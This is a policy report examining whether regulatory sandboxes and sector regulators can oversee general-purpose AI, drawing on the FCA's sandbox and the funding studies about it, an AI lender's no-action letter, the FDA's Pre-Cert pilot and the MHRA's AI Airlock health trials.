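# Whether regulatory sandboxes and sector regulators can oversee general-purpose AI

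## What are regulatory sandboxes, sector regulators and general-purpose AI?

In a regulatory sandbox, selected firms test a new product for a limited time under a regulator's supervision, with guidance and often with some rules relaxed. A sector regulator is a public body that oversees one industry or activity, such as finance, medical devices or telecoms. Many governments want to use sandboxes and sector regulators for much of their oversight of artificial intelligence, including general-purpose AI models. These models can do many different tasks, and companies can build them into products in any sector. The large language models behind chatbots are a familiar example. "Frontier AI" usually means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

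Regulatory sandboxes and sector regulators both predate general-purpose AI. Financial regulators designed sandboxes for firms that wanted to test a new product on the public, and legislatures set up most sector regulators to oversee industries whose members they could list. It isn't obvious that either suits a technology used in every industry.

### A firm's way through a sandbox

The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises how financial firms treat their customers, opened its sandbox in 2016, and many later schemes resemble it. Suppose an unlicensed start-up has software that gives investment advice without a human adviser, known as robo-advice. To get a licence in the ordinary way, the firm would have to spend a lot of money before learning whether anybody wanted the product, and the regulator would have to judge an algorithm it had never seen in use.

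The firm first submits a proposal. The FCA's *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), the scheme's founding document, requires the firm to show that its product belongs to financial services, that it differs markedly from what is already on offer, that consumers stand to gain, that the firm needs a sandbox, and that it has researched the rules and the risks. The regulator accepted 50 of the 146 firms that applied to the first two rounds, and 41 of those reached testing, according to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017). Some of the other nine could not sign up the partners they needed. Today the FCA's *Regulatory Sandbox eligibility criteria* also favour firms that have already done some testing and have a plan with success criteria.

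A case officer then agrees with the firm what to test, on how many customers, what to report, and how to protect the customers. In 2015 the FCA considered several kinds of protection. Firms could limit tests to people who had given informed consent, as in a clinical trial. They could give customers the ordinary rights to complain and claim compensation, or promise to cover every loss and prove they had the money. The FCA preferred to choose the mix of protections case by case, provided that tests stayed too small to endanger the financial system. Every firm also needs an exit plan so that it can end the test at any point with little harm to participants.

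The start-up now gets a restricted licence that covers only the test. For firms that already hold a licence, the FCA can give individual guidance on how a rule applies, write a letter promising no enforcement action over the test, or waive a rule. Only a waiver lets a firm do what the rules forbid. To grant one, the FCA must be satisfied that the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve its purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. In 2015 it could not waive requirements that came from EU law. A no-enforcement letter does not limit what a firm owes its customers.

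Then the test runs in the real market for about six months. An early robo-advice trial, described in the FCA's 2017 account, shows what supervision can mean in practice. Customers filled in an online questionnaire and immediately received an automated report on suitable investments. The firm told them not to act on the report until a second message confirmed the advice, and a qualified human adviser checked the algorithm's output in the meantime.

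At the end the firm writes a final report, the FCA reviews it, and the firm decides whether to launch. If it goes ahead, it applies to have the restrictions lifted and doesn't need a new licence. Some firms stop earlier, including one that triggered its exit plan because too few customers signed up.

### Three arrangements with one name

Governments use the word "sandbox" for schemes that give firms quite different things. Some offer guidance without relaxing any rules. France's data protection authority, the CNIL, runs one of these each year on a chosen theme. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* describes how the CNIL worked with France Travail, the public employment service, on a generative AI tool for jobseekers. The CNIL then recommended that such tools use standard prompts that steer users away from entering personal data and filters that block terms related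 to sensitive data.

Utah went much further and created a sandbox that relaxes rules and penalties. Its AI office can grant a company up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which may include exemptions from state law, capped fines, and time to fix violations. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that a company with a Utah waiver is still subject to California and federal law.

In a technical test environment, by contrast, firms seek data, computing power or expert testers, and legal questions may hardly arise. Singapore's Generative AI Evaluation Sandbox brings together model developers, companies that build applications on the models, and outside testers to work on common tests. In a later pilot there, a chatbot handled English queries safely but leaked confidential information when testers wrote to it in Mandarin. The OECD's *Why AI Sandboxes matter for responsible innovation and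 public trust* cites this result as a reason for multilingual testing. The FCA has also opened such an environment for AI, the *Supercharged Sandbox*. Its first round ran from September 2025 to January 2026 and took 22 of 132 applicants. The OECD counts it as a hybrid because it combines technical facilities with regulatory oversight.

Results from one kind of scheme carry over poorly to the others. A technical test can show that a chatbot leaks data, but a regulator can't use it to judge whether waiving a rule would hurt consumers.

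An innovation hub is a regulator's advice office for firms with new products. It gives guidance but relaxes no rules. The FCA opened one a year before it published its sandbox plan, and Ferguson (2016), in *Regulation and Innovation*, described its work as one-to-one regulatory advice. In its first year the hub helped more than 175 businesses, several times the number that the sandbox later took in over a similar period. A hub differs only slightly from a guidance-only sandbox. Roughly, a hub answers a firm's questions, while a sandbox follows a selected project for months and ends in a report. The OECD acknowledges that no universally accepted definition exists.

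### From one regulator to 93 countries

*Sandboxes for AI* (Datasphere Initiative, 2025) explains that financial regulators borrowed the idea of a "sandbox" from programmers, who use the word for a closed environment where they can test code without affecting the wider system. In Britain, the Government Office for Science recommended a regulatory version in 2015. The Treasury asked the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) whether it could work, the FCA published its plan that November, and the first firms applied the following year. The sandbox was meant to promote competition. The FCA argued that uncertainty about the rules kept new firms from raising money and made some abandon ideas before testing them. Start-ups took part most often, but the first intake also included HSBC, Lloyds and the charity Citizens Advice, as Ellis reported in *FCA reveals identities of firms in its regulatory sandbox*.

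Other countries quickly copied the scheme. In *Regulatory Sandboxes*, the law professor Hilary Allen says more than 50 have a financial sandbox, and describes offshoots for driverless cars and the practice of law. The latest worldwide count is in *AI sandboxes and the private sector* (2026) by the Datasphere Initiative, a think tank that catalogues sandboxes. As of July 2026, it lists 263 sandboxes of all kinds in 93 countries. Ninety of them, in 39 countries, involve AI: 49 are regulatory, 23 technical and 18 hybrid.

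The Datasphere Initiative counted only 31 AI sandboxes early in 2025, but most of the increase to 90 comes from broader criteria. By the launch dates in the new list, 69 of the 90 already existed at the end of 2024. The list now includes schemes that test AI among other technologies, and some that don't use the word "sandbox", such as a cloud computing platform that the US Food and Drug Administration launched in 2015. Seventeen of the listed schemes launched in 2024, 13 in 2025 and eight in the first five months of 2026.

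Governments are still creating sandboxes. The EU's AI Act obliges every member state to provide one for AI. The MHRA, Britain's regulator of medicines and medical devices, announced another for mental health technology in *AI in Mental Health Airlock to support safe innovation* (2026). EU governments have also agreed on common, non-binding principles for sandboxes in every field, which cover eligibility, liability, exit and halting harmful trials, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (2026).

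### Where a sector regulator's powers come from

A sector regulator can do only what a statute allows. The statute creates the body and sets its objectives, which for the FCA are to protect consumers, protect the integrity of the financial system and promote competition in consumers' interests. It also sets the regulatory perimeter, which defines the firms and activities the regulator may oversee. A firm inside the perimeter usually needs a licence, which carries conditions. The regulator can demand records, send inspectors, impose fines and ultimately revoke the licence. It has far less leverage over firms outside the perimeter.

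The FCA's sandbox has never removed that line. Start-ups that wanted to underwrite insurance still had to meet the requirements for insurers, and the FCA found that many couldn't. They could instead sell policies backed by an established insurer. Payment firms could not use the waiver because they came under separate legislation. A technology company without a licence could benefit from letters and waivers once it had found a licensed firm willing to test its product, so the regulator reached the technology company through the licensed firm.

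Whether software counts as a medical device in law depends largely on its intended purpose, the use its maker states for it. Software that suggests a diagnosis may count as a device when software that transcribes a consultation does not, even if both run on the same AI model.

A single law for all AI starts from the technology instead of the industry. The EU's AI Act regulates AI as a matter of product safety, as do laws in South Korea and Vietnam, according to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *Testbed Europe* (2026). Its duties grow with the risk of the use, whether the user is a bank or a hospital. Under oversight by sector, people who know banking judge the banking tools and can act against a bank's licence. However, firms in different industries may face different requirements for the same software, and some software may face none. A single law makes the duties more uniform, but someone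 still has to know what makes a mortgage tool safe. A country can use both approaches, and a European bank must answer to its financial supervisors as well as comply with the AI Act.

### One model in a bank, a clinic and a phone company

A developer is a company that trains a general-purpose model and supplies it to others. A deployer is an organisation that uses the model in its own product or service. The user is at the end of this chain and may not know which model the product or service uses.

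Suppose a developer sells access to one model over the internet. A bank connects the model to its product list and offers customers an advice tool. A clinic uses it to turn recordings of consultations into medical notes. A phone company uses it to run its customer service chat. The financial regulator can question the bank, health regulators the clinic, and the communications regulator the phone company, but none of them licenses the developer.

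Now the developer updates the model, and the new version more often states made-up details as fact. The bank's tool misstates the penalty for an early withdrawal. The clinic's notes record a dose that nobody mentioned. The phone company's chat offers refunds that don't exist. Each regulator hears of a few complaints and can press the firm it oversees to check the output or drop the tool. Nobody has reason to connect the three cases, and none of the regulators has authority over the developer, who could correct the fault for everyone.

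A sandbox might not have caught this, because the bank's trial would have tested the advice tool only with the version of the model running that month. Such trials are becoming common. In 2026, 37% of applications to the FCA's innovation services involved AI, up from 31% the year before, according to the FCA's *What we’re learning from firms engaging with our innovation services* (2026).

Financial authorities have a limited way to oversee companies outside the sector they regulate. If very many regulated firms depend on a supplier, it may count as a critical third party, and the authorities may then oversee it directly. But this power is meant to protect finance, so any benefit to users in other sectors, such as clinics, would be incidental.

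### Learning, capture and gaps

Regulatory learning occurs when a regulator gains knowledge that changes its rules, guidance or supervision. Demonstrating it requires a rule or practice that changed after a trial, and a record showing that the trial taught the regulator something new. Workshops and published reports aren't enough. The OECD likewise suggests tracking "tangible updates to laws and standards". Utah may be an example. Its AI office spent its first six months on mental health, and the legislature then passed a law on mental health chatbots, though legislators might have acted anyway. The FCA's recent trial with would-be issuers of stablecoins, digital tokens that track the value of a currency, is better designed to show learning. Firms tested requirements that the FCA had already proposed, so outsiders can later compare the draft with the final rules. Much of the existing research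 can't show whether regulators learned because, as Allen complains, it measures the money that participants raised and the patents they obtained.

Regulatory capture occurs when a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Since sandboxes bring officials and firms together on purpose, frequent and friendly meetings are not evidence of capture. Stronger evidence would be a regulator going easier on former participants than on similar firms that never took part, or keeping a waiver in place after the trial without data on how consumers fared. Refused applications, halted trials and rules tightened after a bad test would be evidence against capture. Cases where a regulator drops a rule after a trial are harder to judge, because it may have learned that the rule was useless or it may have adopted the firms' view. Outsiders need the trial's results to tell which,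 but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that some regulators share their reports only within government.

A regulatory gap is a risk that no regulator has both the power and the information to deal with. We can look for one by taking a concrete harm and asking who would find out about it and who could compel a remedy. In the case of the faulty update, there is no gap if the financial regulator can name a law that applies to the developer and a channel through which it would learn that the model caused the bank's errors. Cooperation helps regulators get information. The OECD describes an AI sandbox in Luxembourg that brings together 11 authorities and innovation bodies. The members of such a group can share what they know, but the group gains no legal power over a developer that none of them already had.

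## What did sandboxes in finance achieve?

Sandboxes have been used longer in finance than in any other sector, and researchers there have mostly measured how much money firms raise. British start-ups that went through the FCA's sandbox attracted more investment than similar firms outside it. Economists disagree about how much of this difference the sandbox caused, because the FCA chose the firms and may have picked ones that investors would have backed anyway.

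### Did entry bring in investment?

*Inside the Regulatory Sandbox* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2020) follows 56 start-ups from the first five intakes of the FCA's sandbox, admitted between November 2016 and April 2019. It excludes large participants such as Lloyds and HSBC.

Comparing sandbox firms with outsiders would have mixed up the effect of the sandbox with the effect of the FCA's selection, so the economists compared firms that entered at different dates. A firm that entered in 2016 and one that entered in 2018 had both satisfied the FCA, but during 2017 only the first had been in the sandbox. If the first firm's fundraising rose more than the second's, the sandbox is a plausible cause.

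By this method, firms raised about 15% more money after entering a sandbox, or about $700,000 on an average deal of $4.7 million. A firm's chance of raising any money in a given quarter rose by 3.1 percentage points, from an average of 6.1%, which is the source of the often-repeated "50% more likely" figure. Cornelli and colleagues then matched 54 of the firms with 158 that never entered but were similar in age, industry and location, and got almost the same results.

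The gain in funding peaked in the third quarter after entry and had disappeared after about two years. Cornelli and colleagues think the FCA's acceptance worked as a certificate of quality, because the money would have come more gradually if investors had simply been discovering good firms. Small and young firms gained most, and more of the money came from foreign investors and from investors new to the firm, who presumably knew least about it. Firms whose chief executive had a background in law gained less, which suggests that the case officer's advice also helped.

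The 15% is less exact than it looks. Start-ups raise money so rarely that about 94% of the quarterly amounts are zero. Because zero has no logarithm, Cornelli and colleagues added one to every amount before taking logs. With so many zeros, the resulting percentage reflects both whether firms raised money and how much they raised, and it would change if the amounts were recorded in thousands of dollars instead of dollars. They report that other statistical methods gave similar findings. Still, the rise from roughly 6% to 9% in the chance of raising money in a quarter is easier to interpret.

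### A second study of the same intakes

Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022), in *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the FinTech Industry*, studied the same five intakes but reached a different conclusion. They count 111 firms, while Cornelli and colleagues count 118, probably because seven firms entered more than once. They matched each sandbox start-up with a randomly chosen fast-growing company from the same industry and founding year that had never entered the sandbox. Of these pairs, 46 had usable company accounts and 38 had fundraising records.

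The sandbox firms employed 22 people on average, against 11 at the matched companies, and raised capital in 17% of quarters, against 13%. But entering the sandbox seemed to change little. The firms had raised capital in 20% of quarters before they entered and did so in 16% afterwards. After controlling for industry and market conditions, the economists found no significant change in fundraising, staff, assets or liabilities. They conclude that the sandbox did more to select good companies than to speed their growth. They again found no gain from entry when they looked only at sandbox firms and compared early entrants with later ones, much as Cornelli and colleagues had done.

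The two teams studied the same intakes, and their findings disagree less than their conclusions suggest. Hellmann and colleagues estimate that entry lowered the chance of raising capital in a quarter by 1.4 percentage points. But they had only 38 pairs, so the margin of error runs from a fall of about eight points to a rise of about six. That range includes the three-point rise that Cornelli and colleagues found. Hellmann and colleagues did not detect a gain, but their sample was too small to rule one out.

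They also followed firms for up to three years after entry. If the sandbox gives firms a boost that fades within two years, a three-year average will understate it.

Hellmann and colleagues point to the equations as a reason the two studies' results differ. Cornelli and colleagues allowed the effect of entering a sandbox to vary with a firm's age, its location and the sex of its chief executive, so their headline number may describe one kind of firm and not the average participant. Hellmann and colleagues used age and location only as controls. Cornelli and colleagues looked at investment deals, whereas Hellmann and colleagues also looked at company size, which probably responds more slowly than investment does.

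Neither team used the many rejected applicants as a control group, though they might have been the best one. Firms that narrowly missed selection would better show how ambitious start-ups do without a sandbox than unrelated firms from a database would.

I lean towards a modest conclusion, that admission probably helped some young firms raise money sooner. But Allen points out that if investors treat admission as a stamp of approval, firms that the regulator didn't select may find it harder to raise money, and the regulator ends up picking winners.

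### Gains to other start-ups

Hellmann and colleagues think the sandbox benefited the wider industry more than its participants. They counted how many firms from each industry entered the sandbox each quarter between 2015 and 2020. When more firms entered, more start-ups that never took part appeared in the same industry two to three quarters later, and more of them raised capital after a year. One possible mechanism is imitation. The FCA agreed with Britain's first regulated equity crowdfunding platform that investors could certify themselves through short online tutorials and quizzes, and later platforms could expect the regulator to accept the same arrangement.

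This would be an important benefit, since it would answer the complaint about picking winners. I find the evidence for it weaker than the evidence on participants, because the industries are very broad. Of the 46 sandbox firms with matched accounts, 20 belonged to just two categories, computer programming and other IT services, and only five to the main category of financial services. The industries in the analysis of start-ups made up 5% of all industries in the database but contained 51% of its companies. I find it hard to believe that one more firm in a financial sandbox led people to found programming companies in general. A boom in financial software could have both sent more firms into the sandbox and produced more start-ups. Hellmann and colleagues adjusted for lasting differences between industries and for nationwide ups and downs, but those adjustments wouldn't remove the effect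 of a boom in one industry.

### What happened to customers

Neither study measured consumer harm or financial stability. Cornelli and colleagues say that too little time had passed to judge either. Investment is a poor substitute for these measures, because a firm can attract a lot of it while making loans that its customers can't repay.

When the FCA assessed its own sandbox in 2017, it was satisfied with consumer protection. Allen notes that it based this partly on having worked with firms to design safeguards for the tests. That work doesn't show what happened to customers. Finding out would require comparing complaints, losses and prices for sandbox products with those for ordinary products, both during the tests and after launch. Tests are small by design, so most customers meet the product after launch, and Allen cites Canada's crypto sandboxes as a sign that effects on consumers can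 be large at that stage.

In a 2019 speech, *Deeds not words*, the FCA said that about 80% of the 47 firms that had completed tests were operating in the market with the necessary licence. However, a product can stay on the market without benefiting anyone.

Advocates nevertheless use the funding results as general proof that sandboxes work. The FCA's brochure *10 Year Anniversary* gives the 15% and the 50% without mentioning that the effect faded. The Global City's *When regulation enables innovation*, an article promoting Britain's financial industry, repeats both numbers and calls them evidence of a "structural advantage". Supporters of the EU's AI sandboxes now cite the British fundraising result as evidence for the sandbox model, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?*.

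### "6.6 times more investment"

Britain's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology has proposed a sandbox for AI products across the economy. Its consultation paper, *AI Growth Lab* (2025), predicts that participating companies will receive "6.6 times more investment than without sandboxing".

The only source DSIT cites for the figure is the OECD's *Regulatory Sandboxes in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which credits it to Goo and Heo, two researchers at Yonsei University in Seoul. Their paper, *The Impact of the Regulatory Sandbox on the Fintech Industry* (2020), mentions the figure while reviewing earlier work and attributes it to a 2019 trends report by the market research company CB Insights, so it was not calculated there either. The Milken Institute's *FinTech in Focus* (2019) describes the CB Insights report as 104 slides of "big picture thinking".

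Goo and Heo report that about 30% of the firms that completed the first British sandbox intake attracted investment, and that average investment was 6.6 times higher after they left. An intake had about 25 firms, so 30% is seven or eight firms at most. The 6.6 figure compares the firms' investment before and after the sandbox, and start-ups that survive usually raise larger sums as they grow. It does not estimate what the firms would have raised without the sandbox, although DSIT presents it as if it did.

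Goo and Heo compared venture investment in nine countries before and after each adopted a financial sandbox, and compared the changes with those in nine countries without one. In the countries with sandboxes, total investment rose by 37.7% and the average investment by 86.4%, while the number of investments did not rise significantly. These figures probably overstate the effect of sandboxes, because governments in places such as Britain and Singapore adopted them as part of a wider effort to attract financial technology, and a comparison of 18 countries can't separate the effect of the sandbox from that of the rest of the effort.

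Investment of 6.6 times the previous amount is an increase of 560%, whereas the best estimate with a control group is 15%, and Hellmann and colleagues doubt even that. The multiple also comes from a handful of young financial firms, so it is no guide to the effect on the large listed companies and global AI developers that DSIT wants its scheme to admit.

### "40% faster to market"

DSIT also says, again citing the OECD, that sandboxes can "accelerate time to market by 40%". The OECD took the figure from an article by Truby and colleagues and wrote that the FCA's sandbox had supported more than 700 firms and brought them to market 40% faster than the standard authorisation time. The number of firms points to a mistake, because the FCA had admitted only 118 to the sandbox by April 2019.

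The likely origin is an evaluation the FCA published that month, *The Impact and Effectiveness of Innovate* (2019). Innovate is the FCA's whole programme for new products, including the innovation hub and the sandbox. It had supported 686 firms, most of which never ran a sandbox test. Mortgage Solutions' *FCA Innovate supported nearly 700 firms since 2014* (2019) quotes the FCA's Christopher Woolard as saying that groups of firms in the programme were "being authorised on average 40 per cent faster" than standard. On the day it published the evaluation, the FCA instead described this in the speech mentioned above as coming "to market" 40% faster, a saving of about three months.

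Getting a licence sooner helps a start-up that is running out of money. But launching a product also depends on finding partners, building the software and, for sandbox firms, about six months of testing, so an earlier licence doesn't necessarily mean an earlier launch. The figure also doesn't show that anyone relaxed a rule. Firms in the programme had help from FCA staff before and during their applications, and may have submitted better applications as a result. They may also have been better firms to begin with, as Hellmann and colleagues' results would suggest.

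DSIT uses the 40% figure to argue for sandboxes that change legal requirements. It describes most British sandboxes as advisory and says that those which change requirements "can deliver exceptional economic returns", with the FCA's programme as its first example. But most firms in that programme received advice and no rule changes, so the figure is better evidence for innovation hubs. The time saved is also small compared with the delays DSIT wants to reduce. If the three months saved were 40% of the normal time, a licence normally took seven or eight months, whereas DSIT complains of regulatory decisions that take years.

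### Few users and high costs

Many financial sandboxes other than the FCA's have struggled to find participants. At least ten US states created one, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *Rethinking the SANDBOX Act* (2025), and most attracted few applicants. Several had admitted nobody by late 2021, though Arizona and Hawaii did better. Demand in Britain is still growing. The Global City article reports 194 applications in 2025 to the FCA's sandbox and a related advice service, 49% more than the year before. A start-up gains more from a test in London than in a single American state, because approval from one regulator in Britain opens a large national market.

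An attempt to join up several countries' sandboxes did not solve this. In October 2020 the Global Financial Innovation Network, a group of more than 50 financial authorities and international organisations, opened applications for firms that wanted to test a product in more than one country. Each applicant had to meet the entry criteria of every country it chose. Of 38 applications, nine passed the assessment and two led to live tests. According to the OECD, the two companies were B+S Banksysteme and Bedrock AI, which used machine learning to look for warning signs in Canadian companies' disclosures. The OECD also says that the countries' legal regimes were hard to reconcile. There has been no second intake. Allen sees this as a bad sign for any sandbox that crosses boundaries, and I think the worry applies within a country too. The network's authorities all regulated finance and had much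 the same aims. Regulators of banking, medicine and telecoms have less in common, so a product that needs the consent of all three could easily be held up in the same way.

Regulators have also been surprised by the work involved. In 2019 the office of the UN Secretary-General's special advocate for inclusive finance and the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance published a review of regulators' experience. It concluded that regulators could settle most of the questions raised by sandbox tests without testing on live customers, and that an innovation hub might often achieve the same at lower cost. By the OECD's account of the review, a quarter of regulators had launched a sandbox without first checking whether it was feasible or whether firms wanted it. Regulators described themselves as "unprepared for the level of effort and resources" that applications and testing plans required. The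 OECD also cites a business group's estimate that running a sandbox costs a regulator about $1 million.

A regulator considering a sandbox should first ask which of its questions need real customers. A lawyer at the regulator can tell a firm whether its product counts as financial advice, but finding out whether customers understand a warning on an automated report requires showing it to them.

### An AI lender and its no-action letter

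One American case produced data on borrowers as well as on investors. In 2017 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency that enforces consumer law against lenders, issued its first no-action letter, the American counterpart of the FCA's no-enforcement letters. The letter went to Upstart, an online lender that used machine learning to decide who got a personal loan and at what rate. Its model considered education and employment as well as credit history. This raised a legal question because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids lenders to discriminate by race, sex, age and certain other characteristics, and education can be closely related to race.

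Bureau staff wrote that they did not currently intend to recommend action against Upstart under that law over the model it had described. In return, Upstart agreed to report regularly on its lending, check its decisions for disparities between groups, and compare its model with a conventional one.

The bureau published results in 2019. Upstart's model approved 27% more applicants than the conventional model would have, at average interest rates 16% lower. Applicants with middling credit scores, between 620 and 660, were about twice as likely to get a loan. The bureau said the results for minority, female and older applicants showed no disparities that called for further analysis.

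These numbers are better evidence about consumers than anything in the British funding studies, but they have weaknesses. Upstart supplied the data, and the conventional model was hypothetical, so the comparison doesn't show what applicants could have got from a real competitor. The published comparison also didn't show how borrowers fared after approval.

The bureau gave Upstart a new no-action letter in 2020, meant to last three years. In the spring of 2022, Upstart told the bureau it wanted to add a large number of variables to its model. The letter covered the model the bureau already knew, so the bureau needed time to review the change. Upstart did not want to wait and asked to be released from the letter, which the bureau ended that June. The bureau dropped its no-action policy the same year, then announced in early 2025 that it would issue such letters again, as the National Taxpayers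 Union recounts.

Upstart had one model for one kind of decision, and the arrangement still failed when the company wanted to update the model substantially. A regulator could avoid this by promising in advance not to take action over later versions, but it would then be vouching for software it had never examined.

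## What has oversight of AI in health care shown?

Health regulators judge a product by its stated use and expect it to change little, so makers of medical software face the same problem as Upstart when they update a product. Trials in Britain and the United States have shown in some detail where these rules fit AI badly, but few of the rules have changed so far. A general chatbot can still give medical advice largely outside these rules if its maker says it is not intended for medical use.

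### How a medical device reaches patients

Suppose a company wants to sell British hospitals software that looks for skin cancer in photographs. It first writes down the software's intended purpose, including which patients it is for and who will use it. Detecting cancer is a medical purpose, so the software is a medical device.

The intended purpose also largely determines the risk class, which runs from Class I (the lowest risk) through IIa and IIb to III. The class determines how much evidence the company needs and who checks it. For most Class I products, the company declares that it has met the requirements and registers the product with the MHRA. From Class IIa upwards, an approved body (an organisation the MHRA has designated to assess devices) examines the evidence first. Once the software is on sale, the company must monitor how it performs and report serious incidents. A significant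 change to the software may require a new assessment.

The American system is similar, except that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews most higher-risk devices itself. It sorts devices into three classes under a 1976 law. A company with a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device can use a route called De Novo, in which the FDA creates a category for the device and sets conditions for it. Later products that are similar enough can enter the same category.

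### Why language models fit badly

Medical device law is based on the assumption that a product does a known thing in a predictable way. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Programme Report* (2026), which describes the second round of the agency's AI sandbox, acknowledges that British guidance on intended purpose largely rests on this assumption. But a language model can take on a new task without anyone adding a feature. A company that has tested its tool only for summarising letters has no evidence about any diagnoses the tool may also offer.

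Wording makes it harder to distinguish a diagnosis from information. Telling a patient that she appears to have iron deficiency anaemia sounds like a diagnosis, while telling her that her haemoglobin is low sounds like information, but either statement may lead her to buy iron supplements.

The product also changes, as a company may rewrite its prompts or retrain its model every few weeks. British guidance on which changes are significant is old and scattered. If the company has built its product on another developer's general-purpose model, the developer may change that too. Firms in the sandbox told the MHRA that such changes are hard to divide into separate events for assessment. Monitoring after sale can also miss problems, because it relies on people noticing and reporting incidents, and a model may get slightly worse for months without causing one.

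### The FDA tried certifying companies

In July 2017 the FDA began testing whether it could examine a software company once and then review each of its products more lightly. Nine companies joined the Software Precertification pilot, or Pre-Cert: Apple, Fitbit, Johnson & Johnson, Pear Therapeutics, Phosphorus, Roche, Samsung, Tidepool and Verily. The FDA's final report, *The Software Precertification (Pre-Cert) Pilot Program* (2022), attributes the number to a federal paperwork law, which requires an agency to get approval from the White House budget office before it puts identical questions to ten or more people or companies.

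FDA Law Blog's *FDA’s Pre-Cert Pilot Ends. Will there be a Sequel?* describes a model in which the FDA would appraise a company, decide whether its product needed review before sale, carry out a shortened review if it did, and then monitor the product's performance in use. During the pilot, FDA staff interviewed the companies' engineers, security specialists and customer service teams. They collected 250 indicators and metrics, including complaints, defects and how often a company had to withdraw a release.

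Staff then tried the approach on applications that the agency had already reviewed, replacing some of the software documents with a summary of the appraisal. Reviewers could work with a simple statement that the company was certified or with a detailed report, but medium-length summaries raised more questions than they answered. For new products, the agency planned to compare the ordinary review with a mock Pre-Cert application. Every real application still went through ordinary review, so no product reached the market faster through the pilot.

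In 2018 three senators, Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith, complained that the FDA was exceeding its powers, and the agency responded by tying the pilot to the De Novo route, according to Citeline's *Digital Health Precertification*. That limited the pilot to new kinds of device, and with only nine companies taking part, the FDA had few products to test. Under De Novo, conditions that the agency wrote for a Pre-Cert participant would also have applied to every similar device, including those of competitors it had never appraised. The FDA also couldn't make participants hand over information that the law did not already require. They volunteered a good deal, but in forms that staff found hard to compare.

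The FDA concluded that the Pre-Cert scheme was not practical under existing law and that only Congress could grant the missing powers. RAPS's *FDA acknowledges shortcomings of Pre-Cert pilot in report* recounts that at least one expert had warned the agency of this at the start.

Part of the failure was unrelated to the law. The first appraisals had no fixed criteria, and their results were too vague to support a decision about a product. The FDA also found that even a thorough appraisal could not replace checks of clinical performance and cybersecurity for all moderate-risk devices. The same limit would apply to supervising the developers of general-purpose models as companies. An appraisal could show how carefully a developer tests its updates, and several regulators could reuse it, but they would still need to check whether the model reads a blood test correctly.

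In December 2022, three months after the final report, Congress gave the FDA a narrower power. The agency can now approve a device along with a plan for future changes, and the manufacturer can then make the planned changes without a new application. Each plan covers one device and doesn't certify the company.

### The AI Airlock's first four products

The MHRA opened its sandbox, the AI Airlock, in spring 2024 to study AI products in three settings. In workshops, regulators, doctors and engineers discuss how the rules would apply to a product. In virtual tests, testers give the AI data and questions on a computer. In real-world tests, the AI runs in a hospital on anonymised patient data, but nobody uses its output to treat patients. This protects patients, but it also means the tests can't show whether the AI improves anyone's health.

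The MHRA picked five of the forty products submitted for its AI Airlock pilot. Its *Exploring AI in healthcare* (2025) reported that one of them, Lenus Stratify, withdrew. The MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Pilot Programme Report* (2025) covers the other four.

AutoMedica's SmartGuideline answers clinicians' questions with a language model that first looks up the relevant passages in national clinical guidelines. In a test of 436 medical questions, SmartGuideline made up nothing, while a baseline model without the lookup made something up 23 times. This is good evidence that the lookup helps, but with only 436 questions, SmartGuideline's true rate of made-up answers could still be as high as about 0.7%. The MHRA warns that such errors may be too rare to appear in testing before sale.

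Philips used a language model to write 4,000 synthetic radiology reports. Such reports could serve as test data without exposing real patients' records, but British device law doesn't specify whether they count as evidence. The project also used a language model to judge the reports' quality, and the MHRA worried that the model judging the reports would make the same mistakes as the model writing them.

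The project on OncoFlow, a cancer tool, tried three ways of explaining an AI's results: plain-language statements, reasons the model generated, and calculations of which inputs had most influenced a result. Regulators, clinicians and patients needed different explanations, and no rule specified what any of them should get.

The fourth company, Newton's Tree, makes a system called FAMOS that monitors other companies' AI inside hospitals. Its test covered 180 reports at two hospitals. At one, staff were relying on the AI too much, partly because they were tired and short of time. A laboratory test of the AI alone could not have found this problem, because it arose from how staff used the software.

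### Notes that went beyond their purpose

The second phase ran from April 2025 to May 2026 and accepted seven of 51 applicants. The MHRA helped choose the questions and the tests, but the companies ran all virtual and real-world tests and analysed the results themselves, according to the MHRA's *AI Airlock Sandbox Phase 2 Case Study Report*. This is a reason for some caution about the companies' numbers.

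TORTUS, made by Tortus AI, listens to a consultation and drafts the clinical note. The legal question is when such a tool goes from recording a doctor's decisions to suggesting them. Tortus AI ran the tool alongside real clinical work. Without active guardrails, about 39% of notes showed signs of output beyond the tool's intended purpose. With guardrails, 20% still did, although nobody had asked the tool for such output. These are possible departures from the intended purpose, so the figures are not a rate of medical errors.

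Tortus AI tested two safety mechanisms. A filter that removes invented content worked in both virtual tests and real use. A second mechanism, meant to stop people from manipulating the model with hostile prompts, sharply reduced departures from the tool's intended purpose in virtual tests. It made no significant difference in real use, because doctors weren't trying to trick the tool. Manufacturers who test mainly against attackers may therefore overestimate how well their safeguards work in ordinary use.

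The tool's precision was 0.989, so only about 1% of what it produced was wrong. Workshop participants expected this accuracy to create a new problem, because doctors would check less carefully as they came to trust the tool. The MHRA now advises makers to assume that human review can weaken over time. Review time and the number of edits might show when it does.

Numan, a weight-loss company, brought the workshop an AI system that talks with patients and monitors them. Participants considered when such a product turns from a wellness aid into a medical device. They were comfortable with the AI giving general advice on diet and exercise, but not with it explaining a patient's own test results, remembering earlier conversations, and tailoring its advice to a condition as part of a clinical service. Each of these features might be low-risk on its own, so a company that reviews its features one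 at a time could end up with a medical device without deciding to make one.

Participants in the same workshop gave weight to disclaimers and careful wording when they discussed intended purpose in the abstract, but they judged concrete products mostly by what the products did.

NHS England's Safe Summarisation, which drafts summaries for patients leaving hospital, tested the kind of plan for future changes that the FDA can now approve. The plan covered changes to the prompts, reference data, underlying general-purpose model and monitoring. For each change, it listed the trigger, the evidence NHS England would need and who had to approve it. The hospital service would use the same measures, such as the rate of invented statements, to monitor the tool daily and to decide whether a change could go ahead. A change would stop if the new version missed the threshold.

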